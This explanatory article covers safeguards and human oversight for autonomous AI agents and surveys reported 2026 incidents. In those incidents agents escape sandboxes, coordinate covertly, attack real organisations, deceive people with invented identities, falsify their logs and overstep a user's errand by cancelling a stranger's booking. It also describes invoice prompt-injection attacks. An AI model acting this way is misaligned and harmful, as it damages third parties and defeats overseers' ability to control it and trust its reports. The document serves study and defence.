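# Layered safeguards and human supervision for autonomous AI agents

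## What are AI agents, and what does it mean to assure and supervise them?

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it choose and carry out actions towards a goal over many steps. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. The software can act on that text by running code, sending an email, changing a database or paying a bill. Assuring an agent means giving other people good reasons, which they can check, to believe that it is acceptably safe for a stated use. Supervising it means watching what it does and being able to step in. Engineers first developed most of the ideas behind assurance and supervision for reactors, aircraft and ships. The incidents of 2026, when agents went beyond limits that their operators had set, made those ideas urgent for AI.

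### How an agent works

Definitions of an agent vary, but according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), most stress autonomy, the pursuit of goals and long, complex tasks. The European Union's definition, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) quotes, covers systems that act with limited human interaction to "fulfill goals rather than isolated tasks". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, defines an agent more precisely, as a system that runs a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. This definition excludes a chatbot that answers a single question and a workflow whose steps a programmer fixed beforehand.

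Suppose a company asks an agent to settle a customer's complaint about a double charge. The harness, which is the software around the model, gathers a context containing the instructions, the complaint and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a lookup of the customer's account. The model cannot run the lookup itself, so the harness runs it and adds the result to the context. The model then uses the longer context to choose the next step, perhaps a refund and then an email. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) sets out a design for robots that uses the same loop as coding agents and ends the task when the model replies without a tool call.

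So everything the model does to the world passes through the harness, which makes the harness the natural place for permissions and checks. (Reid and colleagues keep "harness" for the part that runs the loop and call the added tools and memory the "scaffold". Others use one word for all of it.)

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's model decides at each step what to do next, that two runs of the same task may take different paths, and that the safety of a step depends on the steps before it. For example, an email to an outside address is usually routine, but it is a leak if the agent opened the payroll file two steps earlier and pasted in the contents.

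When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person normally has a chance to notice before it causes harm, but an agent can delete the wrong folder before anyone has that chance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to write, stresses that an agent's failure can do harm directly, with no opportunity for anyone to intervene. One of its examples is an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. The report also describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website or database that the agent will read. An agent that follows them may go beyond giving a bad answer and act with all the access its user gave it.

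Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100, and errors strike independently, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 times in 100. This estimate is too pessimistic for real agents, because the loop lets them notice and repair some of their errors. But it explains why Reid and colleagues put reliability, meaning consistent success across repeated trials, above the ability to succeed once under good conditions.

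### Assurance, safety and compliance

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so very rarely. They quantify "rarely", for example as no more than once in a million demands. Assurance is the work of justifying that claim, whereas safety is a property of the system itself, that of being unlikely to cause harm. An agent may therefore be safe before anyone has shown it, and a claim of safety may turn out to be false despite extensive evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome recent work that makes AI more reliable, but they do not count it as assurance until someone can justify a limit on how often the system fails.

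Establishing such a limit by testing takes many trials. If a system fails with probability *p* on each demand, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% only when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that a system fails at most once in a million demands, a tester therefore needs about three million trials without a failure, on tasks that resemble real use. The target for computer-controlled machinery is typically stricter, at under one failure in a billion demands. Engineers meet it by combining testing with a near-complete understanding of how the machine works.

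Bloomfield and Rushby think that kind of understanding is currently out of reach for AI models, whose inner workings emerge from training and remain opaque. They prefer to trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, some of which engineers can assure by conventional means. The other approach is to assure the model itself through careful training and examination. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that both are needed, because a guard on a self-driving car has to perceive other cars, which requires AI. Similarly, ordinary code can block an office agent from making payments above a set amount, but it can't determine whether the agent's email misleads its reader.

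Compliance means meeting a rule, and its value depends on the rule and on how people carry it out. For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A firm that names an overseer has something to show an inspector, but if the overseer has no means to stop the system, they are responsible for preventing harm without the power to do so. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an illusion of human control.

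### Defence in depth

Engineers in dangerous industries routinely put safeguards around parts that might fail, a practice they call defence in depth. In a typical nuclear power station, metal cladding holds the fuel, a steel vessel holds the core, and a containment building is meant to contain whatever escapes from both. Automatic shutdown systems and trained operators back up these barriers. An airliner has duplicate instruments and a second pilot, its crew follows checklists, and air traffic control monitors the flight.

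The psychologist James Reason gave the idea its best-known picture. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes layers that include alarms, physical barriers, people such as pilots and surgeons, and written procedures. In practice each layer has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, and the holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one layer usually does no harm, and an accident requires holes in many layers to line up for a moment. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the picture's development over about ten years and credits the nuclear engineer John Wreathall with a direct influence on it.

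Reason also explained where the holes come from, and *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery* applies his explanation to hospitals. Active failures happen at the front line and have immediate effects. Latent failures are wrong decisions by managers, regulators or governments that weaken the defences long before anything goes wrong. With an AI agent, the active failure might be a reviewer approving a harmful action, and the latent failure might be a manager's decision to send that reviewer 400 approval requests a day.

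The picture has since been used in AI policy. In *International AI Safety Report*, an update that preceded the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) used the slices to represent training methods, safeguards in the product, monitoring after release and the resilience of society. They argued that every current technique is flawed, but that layering them can still give much stronger protection.

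How much protection extra safeguards add depends on whether they miss different dangerous actions. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, and their misses are independent, one in a thousand gets past all three. With six such safeguards, it is one in a million. But if one dangerous action in fifty is of a type that none of the safeguards can recognise, at least one in fifty will get through, however many more safeguards are added that also can't recognise it.

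Safeguards can fail together when their failures share a cause. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives the example of a technologist who hangs an x-ray backwards and a surgeon who does not notice, both because they are hurried. The agency finds that safeguards in health care often fail together, and do so more often than they would if their failures were independent. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn in the 2026 report that agents built on the same base model may fail in the same way at the same time. The same concern applies to a monitor that shares a model with the agent it watches.

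### Supervision as a sociotechnical task

Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, described a different weakness of layered defences in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He observed that when several barriers back each other up, a breach of one has no immediate visible effect. The breach makes the work a little cheaper or faster, so the barriers decay under steady cost pressure. He read the court reports on Chernobyl, Bhopal and other disasters as showing that whole organisations had drifted towards the accident, rather than that independent failures had coincided by chance.

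One of Rasmussen's cases is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. His diagram traces the disaster back to ship design, excess cargo and passengers, time pressure from management and a transfer to a port with a different berth. People in separate departments were each saving money or time, and none of them could see which defences the others had already used up. He argued that if the crew had not made the last slip, another would very likely have triggered the accident later.

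In this sociotechnical explanation, the system that has to be safe includes the people, the organisation and the rules as well as the machine. Rasmussen set out the levels at which people control a hazard. The right-hand column of the table applies these levels to an AI agent.

| Level | What it passes down | Who or what is there when an agent is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | Legislators and ministers |
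| Regulators and associations | Regulations | Enforcement agencies, industry and professional bodies |
| Company | Company policy | The leadership of the firms that build and use the agent |
| Management | Plans | Managers who decide what the agent may touch and who watches it |
| Staff | Actions | People who set tasks, approve steps and answer alarms |
| Work | | The agent's loop, acting on files, accounts and machines |

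People at each level interpret what they receive from the level above and add local detail. Logs, incident reports and accident analyses go back up, and Rasmussen thought them just as important, writing that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." A board can't correct for its agent's near misses if it never hears about them.

The levels also change at different speeds, with technology changing faster than management, and management faster than legislation. Rasmussen cites a figure of six to ten years for American regulators to develop adequate detailed rules. This delay is one reason they came to rely on a "general duty clause", which broadly requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised serious hazards. At that pace, a detailed rule on agents begun in late 2026 would arrive between 2032 and 2036.

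Gaube and colleagues base their account of human oversight on Rasmussen's levels. An overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it, and both depend on training, the software and the time an employer allows. Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight by time scale. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist corrects one faulty AI report on the spot, a system designer watches for a decline over many reports and retrains the system, and a compliance officer enforces the hospital's legal and contractual duties.

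### Rules, and the bodies behind them

The upper levels produce several kinds of rule, some more binding than others. A technical standard is a specification that experts agree through a set procedure, so that different firms can build, test or manage something in the same way. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Standards are normally voluntary unless a law, contract or government purchasing rule requires them. Official guidance is a public body's advice on good practice, such as Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Ignoring guidance is not in itself an offence, though after an accident a court may ask why a firm ignored it. A law, such as the EU's AI Act, binds everyone within its scope, usually with penalties.

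These texts come from different kinds of bodies. A standards body convenes experts and publishes the result, but has no power to punish anyone. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, usually without power to enforce rules. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the British one as a support to "risk owners", the people in critical industries who must answer for a hazard. A regulator can typically demand documents, investigate and impose fines. These roles can overlap. For example, the US government's AI testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and works on standards as well as tests. Bengio and colleagues found that, as of February 2026, most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were still voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legally required.

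### Who is responsible for an agent

Four parties recur in these rules. The developer builds the model or the agent. The deployer, such as an insurer processing claims, puts it to use. The cloud provider rents out the computers the agent runs on and often controls the accounts and network connections. The user gives the agent tasks or otherwise interacts with it, and may be an employee of the deployer or a member of the public.

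One firm can hold several of these roles. A developer that uses its own agent internally is also the deployer, and an insurer that builds a harness around another company's model becomes an agent's developer. Anyone can download and alter an open-source agent, so the original developer may not know who deploys it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single party can ensure an agent's reliability and security. The developer can retrain the model but may never see the insurer's data, while the insurer can withdraw the agent's access to the payment system but has little means of examining the model. Reid and colleagues add that even a deployer with full control of its own agents loses that control once they interact with other organisations' agents, because some failures arise from interactions that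 no single organisation controls.

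## What happened when agents went beyond their limits in 2026?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, a British government institute and a gym member in Australia each disclosed that an AI agent had gone well beyond what anyone had asked it to do. These were control incidents, in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that breach the limits its operator set. In three of the cases, the operator was testing how well agents could hack and had asked them to attack a target, but the agents went on to attack, or try to deceive, people and companies outside the test.

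### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret code, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. In its first account of the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had left out the filters that normally stop its models from hacking because it wanted to measure the most they could do. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, whose only outside connection was a service for installing software packages.

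The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI counted 41 Hugging Face servers on which agents had run their own code and four private code repositories they had downloaded.

OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), mostly covers 7 to 13 July, when roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but the agents had turned the package service into a message board, where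 they shared discoveries and divided up the work.

Investigators found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the test's solutions, as OpenAI had thought in July. Within hours, the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exploits. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check their records and reject any flag obtained by a shortcut. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their score.

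Many of the agents also had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The first signs came two months before the attack. On 8 May, in a training run, an agent filling in a spreadsheet that depended on files it could not open tried and failed to get online. Four days later, another agent left the first note asking other agents for help. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around then an OpenAI team saw the messages and the forbidden connections. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

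In early July the agents' activity overwhelmed the package service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board, and by the next day agents had built a new one. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI began a wider inquiry on 19 July, after an alert about an attack on its internal systems. Its team had first seen something wrong almost eight weeks earlier. Staff connected the two attacks on 20 July.

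The sandbox failed, and a second safeguard was missing. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have called in security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may overstate what it could have caught in July, because OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques after studying the incident. A different alarm had reached staff two weeks before the breach, but they lacked a clear rule for when to stop a run and a way for the team that saw the messages in May to reach the people in charge in July. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

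### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, all in tests that involved an outside firm, Irregular. Each model's task was to find a flag on another machine in a fictional network. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where the model could look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the test machines were in fact online.

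In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised at some point in each run that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. Early on, Mythos 5 had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later again concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks gave the year as 2026.

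The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the target was real, and it stopped.

Nobody noticed these incidents at the time. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything. The safeguard that failed was the isolation of the test machines, which neither company had properly checked, and nobody was monitoring the logs live. A longer search found one more case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, it happened in January and Anthropic did not find it until August.

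### An agent approaches real people

In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked agents to break into a simulated network and find protected data. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' hacking filters, so the agents could get online without escaping any containment. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

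In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer still refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

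AISI's security staff noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when a general monitoring system flagged unusual data leaving the institute. They shut down every run within about an hour. AISI concedes that live monitoring built for the test could have caught the behaviour sooner. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not revisited that decision quickly enough. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not seemed necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible within its proper limits, but agents misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed.

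### The gym booking

Andrew, an Australian who works in the AI industry, wanted a place in a sold-out gym class. He was using OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act as a personal assistant. Willison (2026) identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew then asked it to move him up a waiting list, where he was fourth. The agent discovered that the system let one customer cancel another's reservation and tested this on the first person on the list. The cancellation went through.

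Andrew found out immediately because the agent told him. When he asked it to reverse the change, it replied, "bad news — I can't add them back" (quoted in Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*). The gym's software did not check who was cancelling, and no safeguard made the agent ask Andrew first. The day after ABC News broke the story, Australia's cyber security agency issued a notice pointing out that he had never explicitly approved the cancellation (ASD, 2026).

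### Failures of judgement and failures of the system

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, sort the failures in the four cases by where they mainly lie. Model-level failures concern how a model interprets and pursues its goal. System-level failures are weaknesses in what surrounds the model, including its harness, its permissions and the people overseeing it. Of their ten types of failure, two are model-level, five are system-level and three are both.

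| Failure | Main level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the stated result by an unwanted route | Model | The gym agent cancelled a stranger's reservation |
| Deception | Model | The agent in AISI's test invented identities |
| Coordination that nobody authorised | Both | OpenAI's agents built a message board |
| Isolation that does not hold | System | Anthropic's test machines were online |
| Too much access, or poorly defined access | System | Agents in AISI's test could open accounts and contact real people |
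| Unclear limits on what is allowed | Both | An agent in AISI's test treated an unrelated project as part of its task |
| Weak identity checks | System | Claude models got into real systems that had weak passwords |
| Weak permission checks | System | The gym's software let one customer cancel another's place |
| Inadequate monitoring | System | OpenAI staff saw signs in May but missed the wider risk |
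| Failure to stop or ask | Both | Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real target |

Lu and Bengio's labels mark the main location of a failure and do not rule out other causes. This caution is warranted because the evidence is mixed. Some of OpenAI's agents found the message board and did not join in, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Others in the same sandbox noted that the attack was out of scope but went ahead. Lu and Bengio quote one of these: "However, task impossible. Peers doing it. We should continue." Since the surroundings were the same, the difference must come from the agents' judgement or from which messages each of them happened to read.

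However, OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the harness and standing instructions it uses in ChatGPT, and the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. These are changes to the system, but the instructions work by changing what the model attempts, so the system and model levels are hard to separate in practice.

Anthropic also seems to have found it hard to separate operational failures from alignment failures. In July it considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" because the models had been misinformed about where they were. Its fuller assessment in September contradicts that explanation, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. The July account already contained some evidence against its conclusion. False instructions can explain why Opus 4.7 began its attack, but they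 are a poor excuse for continuing after it recognised that its target was a real company.

In the gym case, the missing permission check was in software that neither Andrew nor Anthropic controlled, so neither could fix it. An agent that can use any website will encounter many such gaps that its operator can't repair.

### What the tests can tell us about ordinary use

The three test cases happened in unusual conditions. The operators had asked the agents to hack and had removed filters that customers' agents normally have, and some of the tasks were impossible. AISI warns that it saw a small number of events in a very specific setting and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere. It is also unsure when its agent understood that it was dealing with the real world. Security executives interviewed for *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) thought the incidents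 might not apply broadly to businesses that don't test advanced hacking models, but they also warned against assuming that an AI provider's built-in safeguards will be enough.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs at AISI, while Anthropic found six bad runs in 141,006. These figures can't be compared, because AISI repeated one hard challenge with open internet access and Anthropic counted runs from many different tests. Neither is an estimate of how often an agent would misbehave in other work, such as handling invoices in an office.

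The behaviour is harder to dismiss as a product of hacking tests. OpenAI's trouble began with a spreadsheet and a missing data file, in training runs unrelated to hacking. AISI reported in early August that it saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but ABC published its story about the gym less than a week later. Lu and Bengio give that case particular weight because it involved a routine errand and an ordinary software weakness. It is only one case, and the evidence comes largely from Andrew and his agent's messages. Still, it follows the same pattern as the larger incidents, in which an agent finds the permitted route blocked, looks for another and takes it if nothing stops it.

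### Containment or detection?

Commentators drew different lessons from the breakouts, and some blamed the operators for failing to contain their agents. *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* (O'Brien, 2026) took the breakouts as evidence of flawed evaluations rather than rogue models. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argued that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents, and that the press had uncritically accepted the industry's account of how powerful they were. On this view, the remedy is tighter containment, with fewer connections, narrower permissions and a sandbox that someone has checked.

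The Anthropic incidents fit this view well, since closing one connection would have prevented the break-ins the company disclosed in July. AISI also drew a lesson about containment and now requires its staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. The OpenAI case fits less well. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. After OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and resumed testing, the agents discovered others within about a day. Higgins is right that the restrictions were inadequate, but this became clear only after the agents got out.

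In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, Verma (2026) argues that detection should come first because nobody can contain a loss of control they haven't detected. Verma says the labs rushed to tighten containment after the summer's incidents, while their ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind. The delays in finding incidents support this. Anthropic took about three months to find the April incident and about seven to find the one from January, while AISI took three days with a monitor that was not even designed for the purpose.

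But detection only helps if someone acts on it in time. OpenAI's staff had an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. Andrew learned of the cancellation at once but could not undo it. Agents may also interfere with the evidence. METR's investigators found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran, though always on a small scale. Lu and Bengio worry that a capable agent might notice it is being monitored and change its behaviour, so they propose a monitor that runs separately and receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and that one of those agents had taken part in the attack. The investigators do not think it deceived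 them, but they cannot confirm this.

The choice between containment and detection therefore depends on the kind of flaw. If an operator could have found the flaw by looking, as at Anthropic, containment is the easier fix. Unknown flaws require detection, backed by someone with the authority to stop the run. An irreversible action, like the cancelled booking, needs a check before it happens.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thinks the agents' goals are a larger problem than the security of test environments. She told Sabin that concentrating only on securing those environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months and will search just as hard for holes. OpenAI's records give her view some support, showing that complex cheating became more common during a training run that fed into the main model behind the attack, and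 that the training then reinforced it. OpenAI says it now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. Cotra also wants uniformly enforced minimum standards for all developers.

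## What are the layers around an agent, and how do they work together?

Suppose a company's purchasing agent receives a €4,800 invoice from a supplier it pays every month. The goods have arrived and the amount is correct, but the account number is new, and a note on the invoice says the supplier has changed banks. The agent proposes to pay. The invoice may be genuine, or a criminal may have written it in the supplier's name, an old fraud that also works on people. The newer danger is text that targets the agent itself. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, describes a very similar case in which an instruction hidden in a realistic invoice makes the agent replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's.

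Six kinds of safeguard can stand between this proposal and the bank, each drawing on different information.

### Training and instructions

The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and resist manipulation. The deployer adds written instructions, such as a rule never to accept new bank details from an invoice. This layer can use the most information, because the model processes everything in its context, including the note, the order and any past payments that the harness supplies. The model can decline to pay, ask a question or look for confirmation. This layer adds almost nothing to the cost of processing each invoice, though an overcautious model will delay payments to honest suppliers.

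Models differ widely in how well they handle dishonest suppliers. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) put models in charge of a simulated business for a year. Some suppliers charged for a full order and delivered only part of it. GPT-5.5 placed 17 orders with such suppliers, and in one documented case it never compared the warehouse stock with what it had ordered. Claude Opus 4.6 asked the supplier in that case for a single quote and never bought anything from it.

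This layer's weakness is that instructions and evidence reach the model as the same kind of text. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) exploits this in a test where the agent must flag invoices whose account numbers don't match the supplier's record. The attacker leaves the task unchanged but writes in a planted reference note that reviewers have already cleared certain mismatches as leftovers from a "bank migration". The attacker also edits the agent's guidance to make consulting the note a normal step. An agent that falls for this is following what looks like company procedure.

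Bengio and colleagues reported in their 2025 update that attackers given ten tries could get injected instructions past leading models about half the time. That figure covers models released up to July 2025, and the rate had been falling, so it is a poor guide to current models. *A2AS* recommends putting tags around the invoice's text to mark it as untrusted and telling the agent to treat it with suspicion. Both measures still depend on how the model responds to them.

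### Identity and credentials

A bank that receives a payment order needs to know who is giving it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, separate four things that people call an agent's identity:

- The model is the trained artefact, which thousands of agents may share.
- The agent is a particular configuration of instructions, tools and credentials.
- The workload is one running copy on one machine.
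- The delegated identity is the authority that a person or organisation has passed on.

Delegated identity matters most for the payment. A well-designed credential would show that the agent acts for the purchasing department, can pay only approved suppliers and loses this power at the end of the day. Each further handover should narrow the authority, so if the agent passes the job to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should be able to make only this one payment.

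According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run agents on shared keys, which are secret codes that several programs use. If five agents share a key, the bank can't tell from its records which of them made a payment, and the company can't cut off one without cutting off all five. Separate identities take administrative work, because someone has to issue, renew and revoke credentials for agents that may exist for only a few minutes.

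A credential can block someone impersonating the purchasing agent, and it lets investigators trace a payment afterwards. But as Otsuka and colleagues point out, proving an agent's identity doesn't guarantee how it will behave. In the invoice fraud, the agent has valid credentials, and it is the supplier who uses a false identity.

### Least privilege and isolation

Least privilege limits the damage that a fooled agent can do. The purchasing agent has to read invoices and propose payments, but it doesn't need to edit the bank details in supplier records, so the deployer can withhold that tool. *A2AS* goes further and gives its invoice agent read-only access, which prevents it from scheduling or approving any payment. If that agent is fooled, the worst it can produce is a bad draft. But someone else must then make the payment, which may be the work the company wanted to automate.

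Isolation restricts the agent's surroundings in the same way. Some coding agents start without network access and can change files only in the folder they are working on. Developers need to restrict both, because an agent with free use of one can often use it to get around limits on the other.

These controls also simplify the later layers. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, notes that a list of approved suppliers is far easier to enforce when the agent has only purchasing tools and limited credentials, because there are fewer ways to bypass it.

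A permission system checks which account is requesting which tool, but not why. It can't distinguish a good payment from a bad one if the agent is allowed to make both. Isolation may also have holes that nobody knows about, as OpenAI discovered with its package service.

### Runtime checks on each action

The simplest runtime check for the invoice is a fixed rule. Before the harness sends a payment, it compares the account number with the one on file and holds the payment if they differ. The check takes almost no compute, and no wording on the invoice can change its result. It would stop the €4,800 payment, but it would also hold payments to every supplier that had really changed banks until an employee phoned the supplier on a number from the company's own records. It would miss the fraud if the criminal had already persuaded someone to update the file.

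A stricter version controls where information can flow. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a system called CaMeL that enforces such limits outside the model. A company could use such a system to ensure that the account number in a payment always comes from the supplier file and never from an invoice. The hidden text might then fool the model completely without getting its account number into the payment.

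Many decisions are too varied for fixed rules, so some developers use a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each proposed action. Anthropic built one for auto mode, a feature of its coding agent, Claude Code, after its agents had deleted shared code after misreading an instruction and had tried to alter a live database. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that the feature had become standard on the individual and team plans. Each tool call now goes through the classifier, which adds a little computation.

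Anthropic's own measurements, which gu-log (2026) reported in March, show the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms:

| Part of the check | False alarms, in 10,000 real tool calls | Missed, of 52 real overeager actions | Missed, of 1,000 simulated data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts needless stops from 850 to 40 per 10,000 calls, but it also lets through more actions that the classifier should block. Because the sample has only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

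Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from an outside test, in which the classifier missed 81% of the dangerous actions across 128 scenarios. The testers made the scenarios deliberately ambiguous, so the figure doesn't estimate the miss rate in everyday work. Many of the risky changes were missed because they were file edits, which the harness never sent to the classifier. This is more worrying than the miss rate itself, because a better classifier wouldn't fix it.

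*Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* explains that the classifier doesn't receive the results of tool calls, so malicious text in a file or web page can't influence it. The purchasing agent receives the invoice as a tool result, so the note couldn't influence a classifier built this way. But the classifier also couldn't detect the note, because its input would show only a routine payment to a familiar supplier. To detect the problem, it would need the supplier's record from a source the invoice can't affect.

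The last kind of runtime check is to ask a person. *GreyZone* (2026) tested a banking assistant with an invoice containing a note that tried to redirect the payment away from the real vendor. In one run the assistant selected the wrong payee but then asked the user to confirm, as its standing instructions required. The confirmation step worked even though the model had failed, but it relied on the same model following an instruction. A harness that blocks unconfirmed payments would be more dependable, although a hurried user might still approve the wrong one.

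### Independent monitoring and logs

Runtime checks mostly examine one action at a time, while a monitor can compare weeks of payments and detect, for example, that three unrelated suppliers have all switched to the same bank account.

The one-way monitor that Lu and Bengio propose never queries the agent, changes its inputs or writes to any storage the agent can use. Because it only receives information, it can't block anything itself. It reports to a person or a separate control system, and the €4,800 may be gone by the time it does. Monitoring also takes up the time of the staff who respond to its alarms.

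Logs let people reconstruct what happened. For the payment, a complete entry would record who authorised it, the exact tool call, the result and the rules the harness applied. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a ledger that programs can add to but not edit, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one. Changing an old entry would break the chain, but an entry can still be false when it is added. Agents can falsify their own records, as some of OpenAI's did, so the harness or the bank should write the entry. The log also needs protection, because it accumulates bank details and confidential messages.

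### Pausing, stopping and undoing

A stop control should work without the agent's cooperation, so it belongs in the harness or in the machines underneath. The operator might stop the agent gradually, first slowing it down, then disabling its payment tool, then isolating it, and shutting it down completely only if that isn't enough. An abrupt stop has its own risks, since the agent may already have marked the invoice as paid.

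This layer detects nothing itself, so it relies on the others for a warning. It also works only while the action can still be reversed. A company can cancel a payment it still holds or ask a bank to recall one it has sent. Once a criminal has emptied the account, no software can retrieve the money, just as the gym agent couldn't restore the booking it had cancelled.

Delay is therefore itself a safeguard. If the company holds every first payment to a new account for two days, the monitor and the supplier both have time to report a problem, but honest suppliers who have changed banks wait two days longer for their money.

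### How the harness chooses a response

Lu and Bengio's architecture connects these safeguards at a single point of decision. People first set the goal, the limits, the harms they will not accept and the decisions that need their approval. One component gathers this information together with facts about the current task. The scaffold, which is Lu and Bengio's name for the part that plans, then proposes an action. (They use "harness" for the part that controls information, tools, permissions and network connections.)

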